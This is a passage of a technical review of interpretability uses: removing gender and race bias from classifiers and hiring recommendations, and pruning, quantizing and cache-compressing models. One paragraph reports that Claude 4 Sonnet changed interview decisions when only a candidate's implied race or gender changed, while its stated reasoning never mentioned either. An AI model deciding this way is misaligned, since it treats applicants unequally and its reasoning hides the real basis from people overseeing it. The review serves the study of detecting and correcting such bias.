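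An overall average can hide how badly a classifier treats one group, so the researchers also report

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any single group

Suppose each group has 100 people, and a classifier is right about 98 male professors, 96 female nurses, 30 male nurses and 24 female professors. Its overall accuracy is 62%, but its worst-group accuracy is 24%. The researchers also check how often the decisions match gender, counting "professor" as a guess of "male" and "nurse" as a guess of "female". This classifier matches gender 85% of the time, while one that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time on the balanced set.

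| Classifier | Pythia: matches gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: matches gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 87.4% | 24.4% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 87.5% | 24.4% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 60.1% | 67.7% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 52.0% | 89.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 49.4% | 91.9% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

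With retraining, SHIFT performs almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, an older method that gives the classifier only a measure of how closely a biography matches a list of concepts, does worse in both models. Retraining matters most in Gemma, where removing the features alone also made the classifier worse at recognising the profession. Using gender would still have helped the classifier on the retraining data, but the bias didn't return, presumably because the features that carried it were gone.

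The experiment is weaker evidence that people can make fine judgements about features. They marked 55 of the 67 features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma as irrelevant, so they removed most of the features the classifier had been using. The control with random features is also weak, since most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any one text and removing them changes nothing. Marks has conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well too. SHIFT is good evidence that someone can remove an association by editing a model, but not that doing so requires an SAE.

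Neurons were a poor substitute for features in this experiment. Hardly any were interpretable enough to judge. When the researchers used the balanced labels to find and remove the neurons most responsible for the bias, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% in Pythia and fell to 5.6% in Gemma.

### Filling gaps in the dictionary

SHIFT can remove only features in the SAE's dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) addresses this with specialised SAEs, which are general SAEs trained further on text about one subject. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, then trained SAEs for Pythia-70M further on that text.

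Muhamed and colleagues report that using specialised SAEs instead of general ones raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. The gain is in percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%, and applies only before retraining. After retraining, the general SAEs reached 89.0% and the specialised ones 89.5%. The comparison may also be uneven. Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to remove using balanced labels, which SHIFT is meant to do without. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, so some of the gain may come from how the features were chosen.

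The team found stronger support in a harder test, where they cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their size, so that many features were missing. SHIFT with retraining reached only 57.1% with these small SAEs, but 88.5% after the team specialised them. Specialising an SAE therefore seems most useful when its dictionary has gaps, as it may for a small group or an unusual form of prejudice.

### Hiring decisions in realistic conditions

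*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied whether language models recommend a candidate for an interview, a decision closer to real use. The researchers gave models the same résumé under different names, so any difference in interview rates had to come from the race or gender the name suggested. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

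With simple prompts, these instructions kept the bias close to zero. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

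Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted it. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against women or Black candidates would have missed the problem.

Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

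To remove the bias from inside the open models, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing. For race, they took the difference between a layer's average activations on texts about Black people and on texts about White people. They divided each entry of the result by the standard deviation of the activations there, then scaled the whole vector to length 1. This gives a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, and changed each activation v to

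v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the groups' averages along u are 5 and 7, so their midpoint b is 6. The edit moves activations at 4.8 and 7.4 to 6. Setting every position to zero would also make them equal, but zero is far from the values the model normally produces. In early trials, zeroing left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers applied the midpoint edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

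Adding the edit to the anti-bias prompts reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, yet the edit worked on real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network (Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, versus Georgetown or Emory). An earlier edit by other researchers had only halved racial bias in two smaller models, and it transferred poorly between prompt templates.

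The cost in general ability varied between models. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | MMLU before the edit | MMLU after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Neither measure shows whether an edited model still picks the best candidates. A model could treat two groups equally by becoming worse at judging everyone, and MMLU doesn't test how well a model judges résumés. All the résumés were from information technology, the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description, and the study covered only two races and two genders.

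The results make a strong case that a company that can edit its model's activations should do so, as well as write careful prompts. A company that rents a closed model can't make the edit itself, and the results suggest that it should test the exact prompt it plans to use, since a small change in wording can bring a bias back.

### Does a biased representation predict unequal treatment?

A model can encode gender without using it, so an auditor who measures bias in a representation directly, instead of testing each possible use, may not learn whether gender affects decisions. In the SHIFT experiment, two classifiers took the same Pythia activations as input, which contained gender. The classifier trained on male professors and female nurses made decisions that matched gender 87.4% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the one trained on balanced data.

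The best-known internal score for bias is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It applies to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. For a word t, it calculates

s(t) = (average cosine similarity to male words) − (average cosine similarity to female words)

and compares two sets of words, such as words about careers and words about family. Suppose "salary" has an average similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female ones, while "wedding" has 0.2 and 0.6. Then s is 0.2 for "salary" and −0.4 for "wedding", a difference of 0.6. The final score divides the difference between the two sets' averages by the standard deviation of s.

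Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether this score predicts unequal treatment. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the mix of stereotyped sentences in the training text or by moving the words' positions in the embedding afterwards. They used each version to train a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, then compared the system's accuracy between groups. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between the score and the accuracy gap, and in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

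Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the internal scores and outcome tests in this comparison often measured different biases. The internal score might compare maths with the arts, while the pronoun test was about doctors and secretaries. When they repeated the analysis with words taken from the outcome tests, the correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun test but remained weak or absent for hate speech.

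*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar problem with language models. An internal measure of bias had correlated strongly with unequal treatment when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure was calculated on a different dataset.

An internal score can predict unequal treatment in some tasks if it uses the same words or data as the task. But an auditor who has that data can usually measure the treatment directly, so internal scores are more useful for deciding what to test. If editing a representation changes the model's decisions, that is much better evidence than a score.

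### Cues that nobody suspects

Tests of unequal treatment require the auditor to know which groups or cues to compare. Explanations might help when the auditor doesn't know, since a heatmap revealed the horse tag without anyone looking for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such unknown cues in general.

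The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. The model's score was the share of these images whose prediction switched to the class linked to the cue. If 180 of 200 images switched, the score would be 0.90. They counted a model as biased if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.10 for every cue.

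The team tested heatmaps, TCAV, and rankings of the most influential training examples. When the auditor already suspected a visible cue, heatmaps and TCAV could confirm it, but they worked less well for the blurred background. When the auditor had only ordinary images without the cue, no method could reliably tell a biased model from a normal one. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a cue in models that didn't use it.

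In a separate experiment, 200 people used the explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants notice that a model relied on such a cue. TCAV was the only method that helped those who were warned, and only when the cue was visible.

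*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much explanations differ between biased and unbiased models, and concludes, more optimistically, that some types of explanation may reveal an unknown cue. The score is useful for ranking explanation methods, but an auditor usually has no unbiased copy of the model for comparison.

Looking for patterns across many explanations may work better than inspecting them one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically grouped their heatmaps by similarity. For horses, this produced four groups: one focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, in upright and in wide pictures. With the same method, they found that a second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which tended to be plain blue. They had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps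 themselves. Changing the padding strongly affected the classifier's output, which confirmed that it used the cue.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search a model's mistakes instead. Their method needs images with correct class labels, but nobody has to label the misleading cue. For each class, it first splits the activations of image patches into about ten concepts. It then takes each misclassified image and changes its activation a in the direction that would correct the mistake:

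a′ = a − d∇L

where L is the classifier's loss and d sets the size of the step. Suppose a classifier uses water in the background to recognise waterbirds. It will tend to miss waterbirds photographed on land, and the step will often correct this by adding "sea" to the activation. It will also mistake some landbirds over water for waterbirds, and the step will correct this by removing "sea". The method scores each concept as

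S = ½ × (share of missed birds where the step adds it + share of false alarms where the step removes it)

with each share net of cases that go the other way. If the shares for "sea" are 0.7 and 0.6, its score is 0.65. A concept for wings with shares of 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.15. The researchers treat scores above 0.55 as signs of bias and set those concepts to zero when the model runs. They tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which gender is a misleading clue to whether someone has blond hair.

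| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Suspected biases removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Best result with group labels and retraining | 92.9% | 88.9% |

CelebA is the fairer test because the researchers reused their settings from Waterbirds, where they had checked the threshold against the known bias. The method found real problems in both datasets, but it corrected less than half of the damage that retraining with group labels can correct. The retrained Waterbirds models were also larger, which may explain some of the difference. The method also relies on the model's mistakes, so it finds little when the model makes few errors on the auditor's images.

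### Choosing the right outcome

Even when an auditor knows which groups to compare, whether a model is judged biased can depend on the measure used. In hate speech detection, a false alarm can censor a harmless post in African-American English, while a miss can leave someone exposed to abuse. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured both precision and recall because a system may be fair on one and unfair on the other.

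Checking only who stays near the top of a ranking can also miss differences. A common rule of thumb in American hiring is that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applied similar thresholds to a system that ranks job applicants, comparing its ordinary ranking with nine demographic variants. All nine passed the test of how many candidates stayed in the top 10, but measures of how stable each position was did show differences. A candidate who falls from first place to ninth stays in the top 10 but may be much less likely to get an interview.

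A more sensitive measure can also raise false alarms. One that gives more weight to the highest positions flagged two of the nine variants, but it also flagged the ordinary ranking. The system ranked these applicants less well than the measure required, regardless of demographics. An auditor who hadn't measured the ordinary ranking might have reported this as bias.

### What an edit can break or leave behind

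Removing information about a group attribute, such as gender, can also remove information that the model needs. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) edited CLIP's representations of CelebA photographs to remove gender. They measured how much the proportions of men and women in search results differed from those in the dataset, and how accurately the representations still identified hair colour in the group where accuracy was lowest.

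| Edit | Gender skew in results | Worst-group AUC for hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Gender features set to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Gender direction removed | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Gender direction removed, adjusted version | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the gender features to zero roughly halved the skew, but it left the identification of hair colour in at least one group little better than guessing. Some of this damage may come from the SAE, because this edit replaces the original representation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The second edit combines the encoder weights of the gender features into one direction and removes only that direction from the original representation. It reduced the skew more and harmed accuracy less. The adjusted version, which interpolates the encoder weights first, kept nearly all of the accuracy but removed less than a third of the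 skew. The choice of features also matters, because when the team used a linear probe to choose which features to set to zero, the average skew rose to 0.260, more than twice its original level, although the result varied widely between runs.

Removing a cue can do more damage when it shares a direction with something useful. Vitry and colleagues also tested their method on Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its value. Removing the suspected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images they used to find the concepts. They suggest that the concepts for colour also held information about the digits' shapes.

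Some tasks give a model a legitimate reason to use a person's demographic group. A model that reads blood tests may need to take account of a patient's sex, because the normal range for haemoglobin differs between men and women. The hiring edit acts on every token, so it could interfere with such a task if a company left it on for all uses of the model. Karvonen and Marks say they want to stop race and gender from influencing particular decisions, not to remove all information about them from the model. That is a reason to switch the edit on only for decisions where the group should make no difference.

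The opposite problem is that a model may keep using proxies, such as the words in Bias in Bios that still reveal gender after names and pronouns are removed. Editing activations can catch some proxies that deleting words would miss, as the experiment with alumni networks suggests. But the concepts that Vitry and colleagues found in CelebA were features like hair length, eye make-up and lips, which correlated only weakly with the gender label. Removing them still helped the worst-served group. Removing a single "gender" direction might have left many of these cues in place.

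Concept erasure methods change activations so that no linear probe can recover an attribute, but even an edit that does this perfectly can leave information about the attribute behind. LEACE, which Karvonen and Marks describe, works by making the average activation the same for each group. Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways. Suppose one entry of the activation is always 0 for women, and is −1 for half of the men and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so with equal numbers of men and women, a linear probe fitted to this entry would give everyone a 50% chance of being a man. Squaring the entry separates the groups perfectly, and the nonlinear layers of a neural network could learn to do something similar.

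Editing a model to reduce one bias can also make another worse. Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address this problem. After editing a model for gender, an auditor should therefore repeat the outcome tests for race, age and other attributes, and for combinations such as older women.

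## Can interpretability make models cheaper to run?

To make a model cheaper to run, a developer needs to find parts that contribute little to any decision, and then remove them, store them less precisely or give them less memory. Interpretability can help find these parts. Removing gender features from a classifier, by contrast, changes its decisions but doesn't make it cheaper to run. Whether removing or shrinking low-contribution parts saves money depends on which running cost the developer wants to reduce.

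### Parameters, memory, arithmetic and speed

Suppose a language model has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, which take up 16 GB of memory. Producing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 16 billion operations. If the processor does 300 trillion operations per second and reads 2,000 GB per second from memory, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds. With a single user, the speed therefore depends almost entirely on how many bytes the processor reads. One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, and with about 150 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

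In unstructured pruning, a developer sets individual weights to zero, wherever they are in the model. If half of the weights are zeroed this way, only 4 billion nonzero parameters remain. But each zero still takes up 2 bytes, and ordinary matrix software still reads it and multiplies by it, so the model runs no faster and needs just as much memory.

The developer could store only the other 4 billion weights, which take up 8 GB, but would also have to record where each one belongs. A 2-byte position for each stored weight brings the total back to 16 GB. A map with one bit for each original weight adds only 1 GB, but the processor then has to unpack an irregular pattern, which can use up the time saved.

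Some processors can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four neighbouring weights. This restriction makes pruning more harmful. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the effect on perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning. Removing half of its weights raised this to 7.26 when the zeros could be anywhere, and to 11.53 with two zeros in every four. Perplexity rose less for the largest Llama 2 model, from 3.12 to 3.98 with zeros anywhere and 5.16 with the fixed pattern.

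Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. The remaining matrices are smaller but otherwise ordinary, so the model should run faster without special software. However, removing a head discards its useful weights along with its useless ones.

### Scoring individual weights

In attribution-guided pruning, the developer runs a set of sample inputs through the model, scores each component by its average contribution to the output, removes the lowest-scoring ones, and measures the drop in performance. If the drop is too large, the developer can train the remaining weights for a while, which takes additional compute.

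Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, calculate the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output and passes its value back through the network. Each neuron j divides its share R_j among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

R_i←j = (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j

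Here a_i is the activation of input i, w_ij is the weight that connects it to the neuron, and z_j is the sum of the products a_i w_ij over all inputs. For example, a neuron with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.4 and 0.8 receives contributions of 1.2 and 0.8. If the neuron's share is 1, the first weight gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.4.

The simplest alternative is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. In this example it would remove the 0.4, although that weight contributes more. Wanda, the method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach*, corrects this by also looking at the inputs:

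score = |w_ij| × ‖x_i‖

where ‖x_i‖ is the overall size of input i across the sample tokens. If 3 and 1 are typical inputs, the scores are in proportion to 1.2 and 0.8, and Wanda keeps the right weight. It needs no gradients, only a forward run of the model on a small sample.

For a single token, LRP and Wanda always rank the weights into one neuron in the same order, because R_j / z_j is the same for all of them. The rankings differ only over many tokens, because LRP counts a token more heavily if the neuron mattered to the output there, and LRP's positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

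The two methods' similar results are therefore unsurprising. Hatefi and colleagues removed half of each neuron's input weights in three models. They calculated the scores from 128 text sequences and did not retrain the models. Each cell gives perplexity, then average accuracy on a range of tasks.

| Half of the weights removed | TinyLlama | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
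| Magnitude | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

Wanda did better on five of the six measures, and the difference on the sixth is within the margin of error. Hatefi and colleagues say that LRP can overtake Wanda when given more sample text, but LRP also needs a backward pass through the model. Wanda is the better default for general compression, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by almost 7 points. Both methods also leave scattered zeros, which Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge suit current hardware less well.

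LRP did better at isolating the parts of a model that serve one task. In OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, it preserved the ability to pick the right name in a sentence with fewer weights than Wanda did. The researchers also used it to find neurons that mattered for toxic responses but not for general text. They did this by subtracting one average score from the other:

difference = (relevance on general text) − (relevance on toxic responses)

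Removing the 100 neurons with the lowest differences, about 0.3% of the total, made responses less toxic on average without worsening perplexity. This is more a way to correct a model than to compress it, and the evidence is limited because the same toxic prompts were used to choose the neurons and to show the improvement.

### Scoring heads by removing them

Ablation can score parts of a model by their causal effect on its performance. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, block one attention head at a time and record how much the loss rises on maths, science and general reasoning problems. They convert each head's result into a factor from 1 to 10, multiply every weight in the head by that factor, and prune the weights with the lowest products.

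With 20% of weights removed from Llama 3 8B Instruct, this method scored 70.8% on science questions, compared with 43.9% for Wanda. It did worse than Wanda on school maths, scoring 65.4% against 72.1%. With 50% removed, the model's perplexity rose to 428.2. The researchers blame their treatment of the feedforward blocks. These blocks have no heads, so their weights get the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

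The comparison may overstate the causal method's advantage. Sheth and colleagues report a perplexity of 55.6 for Wanda at 50% sparsity, while Hatefi and colleagues got 9.86 with the ordinary version of the same model. Some scores also rise as more weights are removed. Wanda's maths score was 59.5% with 10% removed and 72.1% with 20% removed. A gap of 27 points on one test isn't very convincing when the baseline results are this inconsistent.

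Causal scores also depend on which part of the output the developer measures. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Scoring heads by their effect on the final answer makes nearly all of them look useless, because the reasoning usually states the answer already and the model can copy it almost perfectly whichever head is missing. Scoring heads by their effect on the reasoning text instead gave much better rankings. After pruning, accuracy on school maths was 27.6 points higher in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32.2 points higher in another. Results for two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show whether they benefited too.

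Ranking heads by the size of their weights did far worse than the ranking based on reasoning text, leaving one of the smaller models with about 1% accuracy. Interpretability clearly improved the choice of which heads to remove, but removing them saved very little. Mishra compared the rankings after removing only 40 or 44 of 336 heads, when even the better ranking had halved the model's accuracy. By a rough calculation, those heads hold about 1% of the model's weights. Mishra also left the key and value matrices in place, because several heads share them, so the model needs just as much memory for long texts.

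The effects of single neurons in these models are too small to rank reliably. Mishra scored neurons separately on each half of the sample data, and the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. Adding up individual effects also didn't reliably predict the effect of removing a group. For all 50 groups tested, the sum predicted that removal would slightly help the model, but removing the whole group hurt it in 90% of cases.

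### Testing again after each removal

One answer to this problem is to repeat the test as the model shrinks. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, prune image classifiers this way. They start near the output and work backwards. For each neuron, they cut its outgoing connections and calculate

effect = average of (new probability − old probability) / old probability

where the probability is the one that the model gives the correct class. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the effect is −0.1. A statistical test for each class then shows whether the change could be due to chance. The researchers keep a neuron if it has a significant effect on at least one class and removing it does harm on average. Otherwise they delete it immediately, so the next test uses the network that remains.

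The C-SWAP tests covered four models, with 10 classes of images each and no retraining. Each score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the percentage of parameters removed, so a higher score means the model stayed accurate as more parameters were removed.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 | 27.4 |
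| Magnitude | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 | 29.1 |
| Internal influence (an attribution method) | 55.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| C-SWAP's score, ranked only once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 39.7 |
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 67.5 |

When the researchers used C-SWAP's causal score to rank all the neurons once, it did no better on average than other attribution methods. The large gain came from testing again as they pruned. Gradual pruning alone isn't enough, since a method adapted from circuit discovery also prunes gradually and averaged only 33.6. On ResNet-50, five of the attribution methods did worse than removing neurons at random.

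These results are good evidence for causal tests in small classifiers, but it's less clear that they would carry over to classifiers with many more classes. C-SWAP uses a 5% significance level for each class, so with 10 independent tests, a useless neuron has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With 1,000 classes, a false alarm would be almost certain. C-SWAP would then keep about half of the useless neurons because removing them would appear harmful.

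A study of medical images shows why a baseline matters. In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) used LRP, integrated gradients and DL-Backtrace to rank neurons in three kinds of image classifier. They scored the neurons using just 10 images per class and tested the pruned models on four datasets, including bone X-rays and endoscopy images.

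| Neurons removed | Average fall in accuracy, best to worst combination |
|---|---|
| 15% | none to 0.2 points |
| 30% | 1.6 to 5.9 points |
| 50% | 19.6 to 25.5 points |
| 70% | 37.5 to 40.0 points |

Malik and colleagues describe pruning of 40–50% as lossless and mention rates of up to 85%, but these figures hold only for some combinations of model and dataset. Vision transformers (ViTs) often kept their accuracy with more than 65% pruned, while ResNets were stable only up to about 30%. LRP generally did slightly better than the other two methods. The published results don't include magnitude or random pruning, so they can't show that interpretability helped. They also include no speed measurements, although the researchers claim faster diagnosis as one of the benefits.

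### The memory cost of a long text

For long texts, much of the memory goes to something other than weights. When a language model generates a token, each attention head compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values. To avoid recalculating these, the model stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

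The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer of size 128, and 2 bytes per number. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 100,000 × 2 = 13.1 billion bytes

or about 13.1 GB. This is for a single text, so two users with texts of this length need 26.2 GB, while they can share one copy of the weights.

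Keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache saves memory, but ordinary models often break down once the first few tokens are dropped. Attention weights help explain why. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so the head must distribute its full attention even when no token is relevant. Models often learn to put this attention on the first token, called an attention sink, because every later token can see it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) report in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* that GPT-2's heads put an average of 42% of their attention on the first token.

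Suppose the first token has a score of 3 and ten recent tokens each have a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20, the first token gets 20/30, or 67%, of the attention, and each recent token gets 3.3%. If the first token leaves the cache, each recent token gets 10%, so the head copies three times as much from tokens that previously got little attention. StreamingLLM, a method from 2023, avoids this by always keeping the first few tokens along with the recent ones. The model can then keep writing fluently, but it can't look up anything in the discarded text.

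A second finding helps with that. Only some heads do most of the work of finding and copying information from far back in a text, such as a clause near the start of a long contract. Researchers call them retrieval heads. DuoAttention, published in 2024, keeps the full cache for these heads and only the sink and recent tokens for the rest. To find them, it attaches a gate g between 0 and 1 to each key-value head:

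output = g × (attention over the full text) + (1 − g) × (attention over the sink and recent tokens)

A short training run adjusts only the gates. It uses long texts with hidden details that the model must recall. The training balances matching the original model's results against making the gates as small as possible. Heads whose gates stay high keep their full cache.

If half of the heads in the example keep only 1,024 tokens, their cache shrinks from 6.55 GB to about 0.07 GB, and the whole cache shrinks from 13.1 GB to about 6.6 GB. The processor also reads fewer bytes for each new token. The shorter caches are ordinary blocks of numbers, so this saving doesn't depend on skipping scattered zeros. But the model's weights still take up 16 GB, so total memory falls by 22%, from about 29.1 GB to 22.6 GB. For a text of 1,000 tokens, DuoAttention would save almost nothing.

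The main risk is that a head may retrieve a kind of information that gate training didn't test. For example, training the gates on details hidden in English prose may not identify the heads a model needs to trace a variable through a long program. Developers should therefore test the compressed model on tasks that depend on distant text, since a general benchmark with short questions could miss the damage.

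### Fewer bits and fewer layers

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks 8 billion weights from 16 GB to 4 GB, plus a little for scaling factors. Some layers are more sensitive to this than others, so a developer can quantize one layer at a time, measure how much performance drops, and give more bits to the sensitive ones. If 8 of 32 equal layers get 8 bits and the other 24 get 3 bits, the average is 4.25 bits and the weights take 4.25 GB. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) draws on interpretability methods that locate knowledge inside a model to decide where more bits are needed. A smaller model doesn't always run faster, because the processor also needs efficient software for each number format.

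Removing whole layers saves memory, arithmetic and time on any hardware. A model can still work without some layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the layers after a gap receive a similar input. A common method is to remove the layers that change the stream least, as measured by the cosine similarity between the stream before and after each layer. This can be misleading because a small change can have a large effect on the output. Suppose a layer changes the stream from (10, 0) to (10, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.995, so the layer looks dispensable. But if the score for "nurse" over "doctor" depends only on the second number, all of the evidence for that score came from this layer. As with Mishra's heads, measuring the effect of removal is a better guide, though it takes more runs.

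Interpretability helped researchers discover some of these savings and only explained others afterwards. DuoAttention and C-SWAP are in the first group, since DuoAttention relies on the finding that attention heads serve different functions, and C-SWAP adapts causal tests from interpretability research. Attention sinks are a mixed case, because developers already wanted to shorten the cache, and studying attention showed them why this failed and how to fix it. Wanda, which uses only the sizes of weights and inputs, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, were developed without help from interpretability. Researchers have since examined how both methods affect a model's internal mechanisms.

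### What pruning breaks

Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped the name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small, which is a useful test case. Its 26 attention heads help the model complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned GPT-2 in 12 ways without retraining it. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the neurons, chosen either by the size of their weights or at random.

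| Version of GPT-2 | Right name | Average logit difference (right name minus wrong) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| 50% of heads removed, by magnitude | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads removed, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons removed, by magnitude | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| 70% of neurons removed, by magnitude | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |

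Removing half of the heads destroyed the circuit, and the model did little better than chance. Removing 30% of the neurons left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place but made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. One head that normally copies the right name now put 65% of its attention on the wrong name, John, and 5% on the right one, Mary. With 70% of the neurons gone, the model was right more often than with 30% gone, but only because the misleading signal had also faded.

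A second circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, responded differently. It relies more on feedforward blocks, and removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude cut its accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads left it at 66.1%. A developer therefore can't assume that parts that are safe to remove for one task are safe to remove for another.

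Faumi and Sumanathilaka are only partly right that accuracy and perplexity can miss such damage. Perplexity did misrank two of the pruned models, but a rise from 11.5 to 74.6 would have warned any developer that something was badly wrong. A score of 17.7% on a choice between two names also shows that the model is misled and not just guessing. The main danger is that a developer may never test the affected task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation of the reversal is also uncertain, because they say that magnitude pruning removed the neurons with the largest weights but describe the method as removing those with the smallest. The experiments cover one small, old model, and the pruning is cruder and harsher than a careful developer would use.

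More careful pruning may leave the internal representations largely intact. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the pruned models. This suggests an auditor can often reuse an existing SAE after compression. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still has the same effect on the output, so the auditor would need to repeat the ablation tests.

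### What survives distillation

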